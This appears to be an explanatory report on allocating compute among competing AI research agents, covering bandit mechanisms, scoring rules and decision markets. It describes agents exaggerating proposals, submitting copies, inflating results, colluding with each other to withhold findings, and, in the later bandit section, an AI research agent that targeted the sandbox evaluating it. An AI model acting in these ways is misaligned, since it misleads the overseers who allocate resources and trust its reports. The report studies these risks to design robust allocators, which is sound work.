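# Allocating compute among competing AI research agents without rewarding persuasiveness over truth

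## What is being allocated, and how persuasion enters the decision

An AI research agent uses a language model to propose hypotheses, write and run experiments, and report the results with little human help. Many of these agents study machine learning itself, so their experiments are programs that run on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs). One of the simplest is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes its loop: the agent reads a plan, edits a training program, runs it for a fixed time, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

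When many agents share a cluster, they compete for compute, the processor time their experiments use. A person or an automated system decides whose experiments run, and the agents can influence that decision through what they write. The risk is that compute goes to the most persuasive agent, even if it is wrong.

### Cheap proposals, expensive runs

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), who run a population of research agents called Research City, write in *A Society of Researchers*: "Proposals and reviews cost little; experiments do not." In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one agent's ten weeks of work on neural network design took about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours. The median run lasted two and a half hours, and the longest about six days. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes a similar point about simulation in other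 sciences, where agents could design campaigns far faster than researchers can run them or digest the results.

OpenAI's figures on its own staff, published in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, give a sense of scale. The median researcher in October used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

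OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) puts the mid-August median at a little over $600. That money pays for the agents' reading, reasoning and code. GPU time for the experiments is an additional cost, and OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

At the big labs, people still make the large allocation decisions. OpenAI reports that humans set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked at agents inside four frontier labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set agendas or budgets. But agents already make smaller budget decisions, for example when one drafts fifteen candidate programs and runs only one of them.

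It isn't clear that agents make such decisions well. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), current systems can handle execution, and the difficulty is in deciding what to run next and what to abandon. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents used hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble but committed too quickly to unpromising approaches. The researchers had seen this in dry runs and tried to curb it by requiring a minimum time for exploration.

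Kanke tested the choice directly. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, then proposed and ranked 415 small experiments. A separate system attempted all of them, regardless of rank, and three model auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that they beat the simpler rule of taking whichever experiment the agent wrote down first. Seven papers is a small sample and the auditors were themselves language models, but it is plausible that the agents had plenty of good experiments and little ability to pick them out.

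### Three kinds of allocator

An allocator is the rule, market, model or person that determines how much compute each line of research receives. A line of research is a question or approach that can support a series of experiments, such as a new training method or a theory of why models learn more from some data than from other data.

In a decision market, traders buy and sell one contract for each line of research, and each contract pays according to how that line turns out if it is funded. The allocator funds the line with the highest price and refunds the trades on the rest. The allocator can instead pay forecasters through a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the forecast and the outcome, or auction GPU time. Betting is appealing because a trader who sees through an inflated claim can profit by betting against it. This works only if enough traders see through the claim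 and somebody eventually measures the result.

Model review copies how human funders work. A language model reads the proposals and scores them or compares them in pairs, and the highest-ranked proposals get the compute. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, use a model to compare candidate programs in a knockout tournament and execute only the winner. Model review takes little compute compared with a training run, and it can assess ideas that nobody has tried. In the simplest setup, though, the reviewer's only evidence is what the competing agents wrote.

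Bandit methods give a little compute to each of several lines of research whose value is unknown, then shift the budget toward those with better results. Yu and colleagues use a related method, a tree search that raises each branch's average result to a power and picks branches with probability proportional to that number. The power is one divided by the fraction of the budget that remains, up to a limit of ten. If two branches average 0.6 and 0.3, the search favors the better one two to one at the start, four to one when half the budget remains, and about a thousand to one when a tenth remains.

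That split depends on results, which should limit the influence of rhetoric, but an untried plan has no results yet. Yu and colleagues give it a provisional weight that depends partly on an estimate from the same model that drafted the plan. Any bandit method with a hundred untried arms and enough compute to try ten must rely on some initial judgment about which to try first.

### When the evidence arrives

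An allocator learns about a line of research at three points: when it reads the proposal, when a pilot experiment finishes, and when a check outside the agent's control establishes the result.

Agents have the most opportunity to persuade in the proposal, because they control every word of it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how misleading proposals can be. They randomly assigned ideas for research on language processing to 43 researchers, who each spent about a hundred hours carrying one out. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. As proposals, the AI ideas had scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the AI ideas scored 4.1, while the human ideas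 still scored 4.8.

An allocator that relied on the text would have favored the AI ideas without any benefit. With only 43 projects, the reversal in the final ranking could be chance, but the much larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is not. Reviewers overrated the AI ideas on average. Because the ideas were assigned at random, the fall can't be explained by someone having selected those with luckily high scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the incentive to improve the text remains. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a method for refining proposals before anyone carries them out, and does not claim that the refined proposals would lead to better finished research.

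A pilot experiment is a small run that helps decide whether the full experiment should get compute. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a pilot when it cannot decide from records of earlier experiments. A pilot produces a number, which is harder to embellish than a paragraph. Still, an agent that designs its own pilot picks the baseline, the dataset and the threshold for success. In Kanke's study, four sets of proposals each contained a test of the same hypothesis. Three of the tests set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed, but reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

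The same thing happened on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set themselves a strict statistical test, and their predicted results occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely set one. An allocator that rewarded agents for hitting their own targets would have favored the models with the easier targets, even though the study involved no deliberate gaming.

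A verified outcome is a result established by a check that the competing agent does not control, such as a rerun, a proof checker or a held-out test (data the agent never sees, used only to score its final result). In AIRS-Bench, the set of machine learning tasks that Foster and colleagues use, the agent submits predictions and never learns its true test score. Kanke deleted the results that came with each finished experiment and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine. But the rerun used the original code, so it would not have caught a bug or a measure that made the results look too good, and Kanke left those to the auditors. A check protects against persuasion only in the parts of the work it covers. It also happens after the compute has been used, so it mostly improves the next round of allocation.

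### Persuasiveness is not clarity

Persuasiveness here means how far a proposal or report moves the allocator's belief beyond what its evidence warrants. Suppose an agent has tried a new training method once, on a small model, and seen a 2% gain. Perhaps that warrants 30% confidence that the gain will survive at full size. If the allocator is 60% confident after reading the agent's report, the extra 30 points are persuasiveness. The agent may have caused this without lying or meaning to mislead, for example by leaving out that there was only one run, or by writing in the tone that its training happened to reward.

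Clear writing moves the reader's belief toward what the evidence supports, whereas persuasion moves it past that point. A muddled account of the same run might leave the reader at 10%, and a clear one, which states that there was one run on one small model, would bring the reader up to the 30% that the evidence supports. Clarity and persuasion both raise a proposal's score, so they can be impossible to tell apart in a single proposal. Verified outcomes distinguish them over many proposals, because clear writing makes the allocator's forecasts more accurate and persuasion makes them less accurate.

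### A hundred proposals and one grant

A small model shows how much persuasion can lower the quality of the proposal that gets funded. Suppose 100 proposals compete for one grant. Each has a true quality $q$, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The allocator sees only a score, $s = q + p$, where $p$ is the proposal's polish, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. The allocator funds the proposal with the highest score.

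The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+v}$, so the top score averages $2.51\sqrt{1+v}$. Of any given score, a share $1/(1+v)$ is quality on average and the rest is polish. Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the winner:

$$E[q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

| Variance of polish | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Winner's average polish |
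|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

With a variance of 4, the winning proposal looks more than twice as good as the best one would without polish, but its true quality is less than half as high. It is still better than a random draw, which would have an average quality of zero. An allocator that knows about the polish can mark every score down by the same factor. This makes its expectations accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so the same proposal wins.

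The formula assumes that polish is independent of quality. It understates how well the text predicts quality if good researchers also write well, and overstates it if agents with weak ideas work hardest on the prose. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores before and after execution, and a moderately negative one for the excitement scores of AI ideas. The model above produces a negative correlation only if polish is strongly negatively correlated with quality, in which case picking the top-scoring idea would be worse than picking at random. The negative correlation was based on 24 ideas, so it may be a fluke.

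Competition tends to raise the variance of polish. The score counts a point of polish the same as a point of quality, and polish is easier to add, because rewriting takes only tokens while a better idea takes insight and usually some experiments. If every agent added the same amount of polish, the ranking would not change, but agents differ in skill and effort. Suppose polish starts with a variance of 1, and half the agents each write 100 drafts and submit the one that a stand-in reviewer likes best. The variance across the whole pool then rises to about 2.2. If all the agents did this equally well, the differences would shrink again, but each agent would be writing 100 drafts, and the differences would grow again once one of them found a new way to add polish.

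Agents readily supply more proposals (one small call in Asaria and colleagues' Research City drew close to a hundred), but enlarging the pool improves the winner's expected quality very slowly. With a polish variance of 4, going from 100 proposals to 1,000 raises it from 1.12 to 1.45, and 10,000 proposals bring it to 1.72. Matching the quality that 100 proposals give with no polish would take tens of millions. Polish makes up four fifths of the winning score on average, however large the pool.

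Real proposals are also less varied than independent draws, so a hundred proposals may contain far fewer than a hundred distinct ideas. For one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team, and they wrote the same experiment first in all eight cases.

Better information improves the winner's expected quality more than a larger pool does. Suppose the allocator keeps the original 100 proposals, with a polish variance of 4, and runs a pilot on each. The pilot measures quality with an error of variance 1, and the proposal's wording cannot affect the result. If the allocator weighs text and pilot by their reliability, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.12 to 1.87. If it uses the pilots alone, the figure is 1.77.

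## Theory: bandit methods when the options compete for attention

A pilot tests each proposal once, whereas a bandit method keeps testing. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and must find the best one while paying for every pull.

The standard bandit problem has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round the allocator picks one arm and sees a result between 0 and 1. Each arm's results vary around a fixed average that the allocator doesn't know. In this report, an arm is a line of research or the agent pursuing it.

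Regret is the value lost by not spending the whole budget on the best arm. If an allocator keeps choosing an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best, its regret rises by 0.1 every round. This is linear regret, and it means the allocator never learns. A good bandit method has sublinear regret, so its average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

An allocator that always picks the arm with the best average so far may never give a second run to a good arm whose first result was unlucky. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms with fewer runs.

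The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Take the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1. The probability that it falls short of the true average by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ or more is at most $\delta$. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets $\delta$ to $1/t^3$ in round $t$, so that $\ln(1/\delta) = 3\ln t$. An arm with $n_i$ runs and an average result of $\hat m_i$ then has the index

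$$U_i = \hat m_i + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2n_i}}$$

and the allocator runs the arm with the highest index.

The failure probability is set as low as $1/t^3$ because the number of runs an arm has had depends on its earlier results, so the bound has to hold for every possible number at once. A proof in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) handles this by adding up the failure probabilities for each possible number. Here there are at most $t$ of them, so the total for round $t$ is at most $1/t^2$, and summed over all rounds this is less than 2. On average, then, the index underrates any given arm in fewer than two rounds.

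Suppose three lines of research have had 100 runs between them:

| Line | Runs | Average result | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Line C gets the next run despite having the worst average, because an average over ten runs could easily be low by chance. If its average stays at 0.40, it gets eleven runs in a row. By then its bonus has fallen to 0.58, and line B gets the next run.

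The rule gives weak arms a shrinking share of the runs over time. If two arms have true averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and we ignore noise, the weaker arm gets about 27 of the first 100 runs, 109 of the first 1,000 and 245 of the first 10,000. Each of those runs earns 0.2 less than a run of the better arm would, so regret grows from about 5 to 22 to 49 while the number of runs grows a hundredfold.

### A fixed budget: successive halving

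UCB suits an allocator that cares about the result of every run. A lab picking one method to scale up cares mainly about finding the right one before the budget runs out. Successive halving suits that goal. Karnin and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) extended it. The allocator splits the budget evenly over several stages. In each stage it gives every surviving arm the same amount, then drops the worse half.

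With 16 proposals and 640 GPU-hours, successive halving runs four stages of 160 hours. All 16 proposals get 10 hours each, the best 8 get another 20 each, the best 4 another 40, and the last 2 another 80. The winner gets 150 hours of testing in total, compared with 40 under an even split. *Hyperband* (2016), a method for tuning the settings of machine learning models, uses successive halving as a subroutine and by default keeps a third of the arms at each stage.

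The 2015 analysis also covers results that gradually settle toward a final value, as a model's error does during training. The more slowly they settle, the larger the budget needed to find the best arm. A line of research that looks poor after 10 hours is eliminated at the first cut, even if it would be the best after 100.

### Arms that choose how attractive to be

Both methods above assume that the options, like slot machines, have no stake in which one is chosen. That assumption fails for a research agent whose reward depends on getting compute. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens without it. The paper's example is a platform like YouTube, where the people who make the videos also write the headlines.

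In the strategic click-bandit model, the allocator first announces its rule. Each arm then commits to an attractiveness $s$ between 0 and 1. When the allocator selects an arm, a user clicks on it with probability $s$. The allocator sees a result only after a click, and that result averages $m$, the arm's true value. The arm can't change $m$ and aims only to maximize its clicks. In research terms, the allocator puts a proposal forward, a reviewer approves it with probability $s$, and the approved run produces a result worth $m$ on average.

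The allocator's utility from selecting an arm is

$$u(s,m) = sm - \lambda(s-m)^2$$

The first term is the expected result, given that a proposal without approval produces nothing. The second is a penalty for any mismatch between how good the proposal looks and how good it is, with $\lambda$ as its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives the attractiveness that the allocator would like the arm to choose:

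$$s^* = m\left(1+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, an arm with $m = 0.8$ maximizes its utility by setting its attractiveness to $s = 0.88$, slightly above the true value because more attractive proposals run more often. Its utility is then $0.704 - 0.032 = 0.672$. If the arm exaggerates fully and sets $s = 1$, its utility drops to $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.600$, a loss of 0.072 per round.

Knowing the arms' true values does not prevent this loss. If the allocator knows every $m$ from the start and always selects the arm with the highest $m$, that arm will be selected whatever it does. It therefore sets $s = 1$, and after 10,000 rounds the allocator has lost 720.

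The allocator can do better by also looking at $s$ and selecting the arm with the highest utility, but its regret is still linear because the best arm holds back only as much as it must to beat the runner-up. If the second-best arm has a value of 0.7, it can offer a utility of at most about 0.51, so the best arm can exaggerate fully, offer 0.600 and still win. If the second-best arm has a value of 0.78, it can offer 0.639, and the best arm has to hold back to about $s = 0.96$. The loss then falls to 0.033 per round and stays there.

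In both cases the allocator funds the right arm every time, and the whole loss comes from the mismatch penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ there would be no loss, since the allocator would want every arm at $s = 1$. So the result matters only to an allocator that is harmed by false beliefs about what it funds. False beliefs plausibly harm a lab, because it plans later work around what a proposal led it to expect.

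### Screening out exaggerators

Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy, UCB-S, adds a threat of elimination to the UCB rule. It selects arms by an optimistic estimate of $m$ alone, so a more attractive headline doesn't get an arm selected more often. It also keeps confidence intervals for each arm's $s$ and $m$, and permanently drops an arm if the whole interval for $s$ lies above or below every desired value that the interval for $m$ allows. An arm that chooses exactly $s^*$ survives with probability at least $1 - 1/T^2$. If no arms are left, the allocator picks at random for the remaining rounds.

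In a Nash equilibrium, no arm can gain by changing only its own choice. In every such equilibrium under UCB-S, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per round. No other mechanism can improve much on this, because worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

The best arm ends up closest to the desired attractiveness because the allocator selects it most often, and so measures it most precisely, and because it has the most clicks to lose. Weaker arms can exaggerate roughly in proportion to how far they fall short of the best one. The same pattern appeared in a simulation where four arms adjusted their attractiveness after every 50,000 rounds to get more clicks. All four stayed near full exaggeration under ordinary UCB. Under UCB-S, the best arm moved close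 to the desired level, but regret was at first higher than under UCB because the screen had eliminated every arm, so the allocator was choosing at random.

However, the screen is slow. With 50,000 rounds, the arm with $m = 0.8$ and $s = 1$ is selected about 6,600 times before the intervals separate, assuming its observed averages match its true ones. Even a crude exaggerator with a value of 0.3 is selected about 210 times. The ten-week project on neural network design ran about 150 jobs. With that many rounds, the screen would never catch the first arm and would need about 100 jobs to catch the second.

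Descriptions can also distort which arms get tested. An efficient allocator learns about one arm from the results of similar ones and skips those that look redundant. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) shows how arms can exploit this when they write their own descriptions. In its "starvation attack", weaker arms describe themselves so that the best arm looks like a blend of the others. The allocator never tests the best arm, infers from the others' results that it is worse, and drops it. Checking arms' claims against their results doesn't help, because the weaker arms' claims are consistent with their own results.

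Li and Zhong's method returns to successive halving and tests every surviving arm equally, regardless of its description. It also removes any arm whose results fall clearly short of what its description predicts. The method beat the alternatives in their simulations, but its formal guarantee requires an enormous number of trials. With 16 arms and four-number descriptions, the theorem guarantees a choice within 0.1 of the best only after more than seven billion trials.

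### Nine copies of one idea

An agent can also get more compute by submitting the same idea several times. UCB gives each arm its own exploration bonus, so ten copies get ten bonuses. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under UCB every agent gains by adding copies, even if it knows nothing about its own ideas or anyone else's.

Suppose one agent has an idea worth 0.6, and a rival has an idea worth 0.4. With one submission each, the UCB rule gives the rival about 109 of the first 1,000 runs, as in the example above. If the rival submits nine copies of its idea, the copies get about 660 runs in total, and the better idea's share falls from 891 to about 340. If the two ideas were equally good, submitting nine copies would raise the rival's share from half to nine tenths.

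Shin and colleagues' solution, Hierarchical UCB, first picks an agent by its overall average plus a bonus, then picks one of that agent's ideas. With the same bonus as before, the rival in the example gets about 109 runs however many copies it submits. Under this rule, regret grows with the number of agents and the logarithm of the number of rounds. A simpler rule that picks an agent at random each time also removes the reason to copy, but it gives the weakest agent an equal share forever.

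The two-step rule has trouble when good agents submit far more copies of their poor ideas than of their best one. In one simulation, the two strongest of five agents submitted their best idea 10 times and each of two poor ideas 100 times, while the other three submitted 1,000 copies of every idea. The rule's regret grew almost linearly. A more robust version, which tests only a random sample of each agent's submissions and explores each agent for longer, found the best idea. It learns more slowly than the original rule when no agent submits copies.

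The proof that agents gain nothing by copying under the two-step rule assumes that they know how good their ideas are. In *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2023) drop that assumption and find that the rule no longer reliably discourages copying. They fix this by keeping the two-step structure but having the allocator test each submission a preset number of times before committing to one. Their setting seems closer to research, since the models in Kanke's study showed little ability to rank their own experiments.

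A bigger difficulty is that AI agents are easy to duplicate. Shin and colleagues point out that copying an agent is harder than copying an idea, because a platform can ask for a bank account or a social security number. But an operator can start another instance of a research agent with one command. The first step of the rule therefore has to choose among the agents' operators. Even then, two operators who use the same model may unintentionally submit nearly the same idea.

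### Inflated results and withheld ones

In the models so far, agents control how their work looks and how often they submit it, but not the results. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) lets arms inflate the results, up to a fixed total for each arm. If these limits add up to $B$ across all arms, regret is at most of order $\max\{B, K\ln T\}$ for UCB and two other common bandit methods.

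The protection comes from averaging, because later accurate reports dilute the inflated ones. Suppose an arm worth 0.5 competes with one worth 0.7 and reports 1.0 in each of its first ten runs, adding 5 points in total. If it reports accurately from then on, its average after $n$ runs is $0.5 + 5/n$, which stays above 0.7 until the 25th run. Each of those 25 runs yields 0.2 less than the better arm would have, so the total regret is 5 points, the same as the inflation. This calculation leaves out the exploration bonus, but regret also rose roughly in line with the total inflation in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

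They also prove that under UCB an arm's best strategy is to use its whole allowance as early as possible. An allocator that can check only some results should therefore start with the earliest. Early inflation is even more dangerous under successive halving, because a research line dropped at the first cut never gets the later runs that would have exposed its rival's inflated results.

Dilution fails if the inflation never stops. If the arm worth 0.5 adds 0.3 to every result, its average stays at 0.8, and it beats the better arm permanently. A flaw in the test that raises every run's score has this effect, whereas later results can dilute an embellished report of one run. The bound also assumes that no arm can damage the best arm's results. Feng and colleagues note that if an attacker can do so, a total manipulation of order $\ln T$ is enough to give UCB linear regret.

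Agents may also report too little. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models an arm that receives a private reward, passes part of it to the allocator and keeps the rest. A research agent might similarly save a good finding for its next proposal, or spend part of its compute on something else.

If two arms earn 1 and 0.8 per run and compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the allocator, gets nearly all the runs and keeps about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, a typical bandit method splits the runs evenly, and they keep 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average. Both arms do better, and the allocator gets nothing. Its measured regret is still low, because regret compares the arms only by what they passed on. Braverman and colleagues prove that such collusion can be an approximate equilibrium under any method with low regret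 against arbitrary results, even if the arms can see only which arm gets each run. They don't show that arms would settle on it.

Their alternative resembles an auction. The allocator asks each arm for its average and uses a scoring rule to reward accurate answers. It then gives nearly all the runs to the arm with the highest average, provided it passes on the second-highest average every time. In the example the allocator gets about 0.8 per round, and no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best arm's value. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) reaches the same level when an arm cannot pass on more than it has just earned, a restriction the earlier mechanism doesn't impose.

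### How well research fits the models

Research offers far fewer rounds than these theorems need. Suppose an allocator has 150 runs for ten lines of research, with average results spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Under the UCB rule above, the best line gets about 26 runs and the worst about 9. That is better than an even split of 15 each, but most of the budget still goes to exploration. Unlike the tree search of Yu and colleagues, UCB also doesn't adjust its bonus to the remaining budget.

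Results also arrive late. The standard UCB rule updates after every run, but some experiments take days, and a cluster runs many at once. If ten GPUs are free and no new results have come in, the rule assigns all ten to the same line of research, unless the allocator also counts runs in progress.

A harder problem is that a line of research has no fixed value to learn. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight runs of the same agent on the same task. The runs' best scores leveled off at values from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps persisted after much more compute. Each run mostly kept refining the approach it had found early on. An allocator that dropped this line of research after one weak run would have judged it by the approach that run happened to find early, and giving the same run more compute would not have corrected the mistake.

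As a remedy, the researchers start four copies of the agent at set points, each with the same files but an empty chat history. They give each copy about 6% of the budget and continue with the highest scorer. Over 13 tasks, this averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with the same total compute. On 11 of the tasks, clearing the history without making copies raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55. The value of an arm therefore depends partly on how the allocator funds it.

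Cai and colleagues score each run by its best result, which is also what a lab would usually keep. UCB tracks averages, so it would favor a line with steady small gains over one with nine failures and one breakthrough. Successive halving can rank lines by their best result so far, but then a single lucky or inflated score can determine a line's rank.

Every method here depends on how results are measured. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes automated research as a search for the highest score from an imperfect evaluator. A higher score may reflect better research or a larger gap between the score and true quality, and a leaderboard can't distinguish the two. Agents have also interfered with their evaluators. The AI Scientist, a research agent from 2024, was free to rewrite its own experiment code, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it sometimes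 targeted the sandbox that was evaluating it.

UCB-S would not catch an agent that did this skillfully. Suppose an arm is truly worth 0.5, but a flaw in the test makes its results average 0.8. The arm sets its attractiveness to 0.88, the level that maximizes the allocator's utility for an arm worth 0.8, and almost certainly passes the screen. The allocator records a utility of 0.672 per round, while the true figure is about −0.28. More rounds would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, because every run repeats the same error.

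## Theory: markets, forecasts and paying for checks

A bandit method learns about a line of research only by running it. The agents may already know something about which lines will work, and a market can pay them to share it before the allocator assigns any compute. What the market pays for depends on what the agents trade.

### Bids and forecasts

The simplest market is an auction that gives GPU time to the highest bidder. A bid shows what winning is worth to the bidder, which may have little to do with what the work is worth to the lab. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman point out in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014) that if the two values are independent, choosing the highest bidder is no better than choosing at random.

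In the earlier model of 100 proposals, if the allocator ranks proposals by bid and bids have a correlation of $r$ with quality, the winner's expected quality is $2.51r$. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.75, compared with 2.51 for a perfect ranking. Overconfidence also raises bids, so an agent that wrongly expects a breakthrough will outbid one that correctly expects a modest gain.

In a forecast market, agents trade contracts that pay according to a verified outcome. An overconfident agent can still push up the price of contracts on the line of research it favors, but on average it loses money doing so.

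### Hanson's case for betting on science

The economist Robin Hanson proposed forecast markets as a way to fund research in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990, published in a journal in 1995). He complained that peer review rewards researchers for "telling a good story" even when they turn out to be wrong.

In Hanson's scheme, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a scientific claim turns out to be true, and the other pays $10 if it turns out to be false. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. A trader who doubts the claim keeps the second coupon and sells the first. If the first sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

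Funders subsidize the questions they care about through an automated market-maker, a program that is always ready to trade at prices set by its current stock of coupons. Hanson imagines a foundation that wants to know the mass of the neutrino. The market price implies a 5% chance that the mass is above a certain value, and a lab spends $300,000 on an experiment to find out. When the lab gets its result, the price is down to 4%, but the result implies a chance of 0.1% or less. The lab bets against the high mass, publishes, and sells its coupons once the price has dropped to 0.7%. It makes $400,000, and the foundation never has to read a proposal or choose a lab.

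However, the lab in this story profits by convincing other traders before anyone settles the question, and a lab with a persuasive but wrong result could do the same. Hanson argues that experienced speculators, who risk their own money, are hard to fool. That seems plausible when the traders are independent, but less so when they are copies of one language model that all accept the same arguments. A lab running such a market among its agents could require them to hold their contracts until the verified outcome arrives, but this would tie up their budgets for longer.

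Hanson also replies to more than thirty objections. One is that few people would trade on an obscure question, which would make its price unreliable. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Hanson answers that a researcher can profit by trading with the market-maker even if nobody else trades. The subsidy then works like a prize, shared among the first people to bring relevant information.

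Another objection is that scientific questions take too long to settle. Traders can sell before then, but Hanson concedes in the original paper that the incentives weaken when a question takes decades. This matters less for experiments that finish in hours or days. A further objection is that rich traders could distort prices. They can do so only by risking their money, and a wrong price gives others a reason to bet against them, but this corrects the price only if those others have enough knowledge and money.

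Judging can also cost too much relative to the bets. Suppose two people have $10 at stake between them and allow 10% of it for judging, but the judge charges $5. Hanson's solution is an "audit lottery," in which the market gambles the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs a judge. If it wins, 10% of the $50 covers the fee. Only one dispute in five goes to a judge, but its stakes are five times as high, so the average incentive is the same apart from the fee.

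Moral hazard seems to be the most serious objection for compute allocation, because a trader who can influence an outcome can bet on it and then bring it about. Hanson expected little trouble with bets on basic facts about nature, which nobody can change. But an allocator often wants to know whether a particular project will succeed, and the agent running the project could bet on failure and then do the work badly.

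Hanson was confident that such markets could prompt useful research, but called it an open question whether they would be cost-effective compared with other kinds of funding.

### Scoring rules

An allocator can also pay for forecasts directly. Suppose an agent reports a probability $p$ that a line of research will succeed, and let $x$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The quadratic scoring rule pays

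$$S(p,x) = 1-(x-p)^2$$

If the true probability is $q$, the average payment is

$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when $p = q$. An agent that believes the chance is $q$ therefore expects to earn the most by reporting $q$. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. For example, an agent that believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.79 if it reports 70%, and 0.75 if it reports 90%.

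Not every plausible formula works. If the rule deducted the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the same agent would do best by reporting 100%.

The quadratic rule penalizes exaggeration. In the earlier example, the evidence warranted 30% confidence, but the agent's report left the allocator 60% confident. If the agent had to submit that 60% as a forecast, it would lose 0.09 on average compared with submitting 30%. It would lose the same amount if it sincerely believed the 60%, because the rule rewards accuracy regardless of intent.

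With several forecasters, the allocator can use Hanson's market scoring rule. Each agent may change the current forecast and is paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's. If the forecast starts at 50%, the allocator pays at most 0.25 in total, however many agents take part. Agents could profit by submitting copies under the UCB rule, but here repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

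The guarantee applies to each forecast separately. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) notes that an agent able to trade more than once may gain by misleading the other agents and then correcting the error it caused.

### How a decision market can reward a lie

In Hanson's original version of a decision market, the allocator funds the highest-priced line and cancels the trades on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this rule gives traders a reason to lie, even if they don't care which line gets funded.

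Suppose the current prices are 0.70 for line A and 0.20 for line B. The last trader knows that the true chances of success are 0.70 and 0.60. Under the quadratic rule, moving a price from $p_0$ to $p$ earns on average

$$(p_0-q)^2-(p-q)^2$$

as long as the allocator funds that line.

An honest trader raises B's price to 0.60 and leaves A's unchanged. A's price is still higher, so the allocator funds A and cancels the trade on B. The trader therefore earns 0, even though the correction was large and accurate.

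If the trader also lowers A's price to 0.55, the allocator funds B. The trader now earns $0.40^2 = 0.16$ for correcting B's price and loses nothing on the false price for A, because the allocator cancels that trade. The lab ends up funding a line with a 60% chance of success instead of one with a 70% chance.

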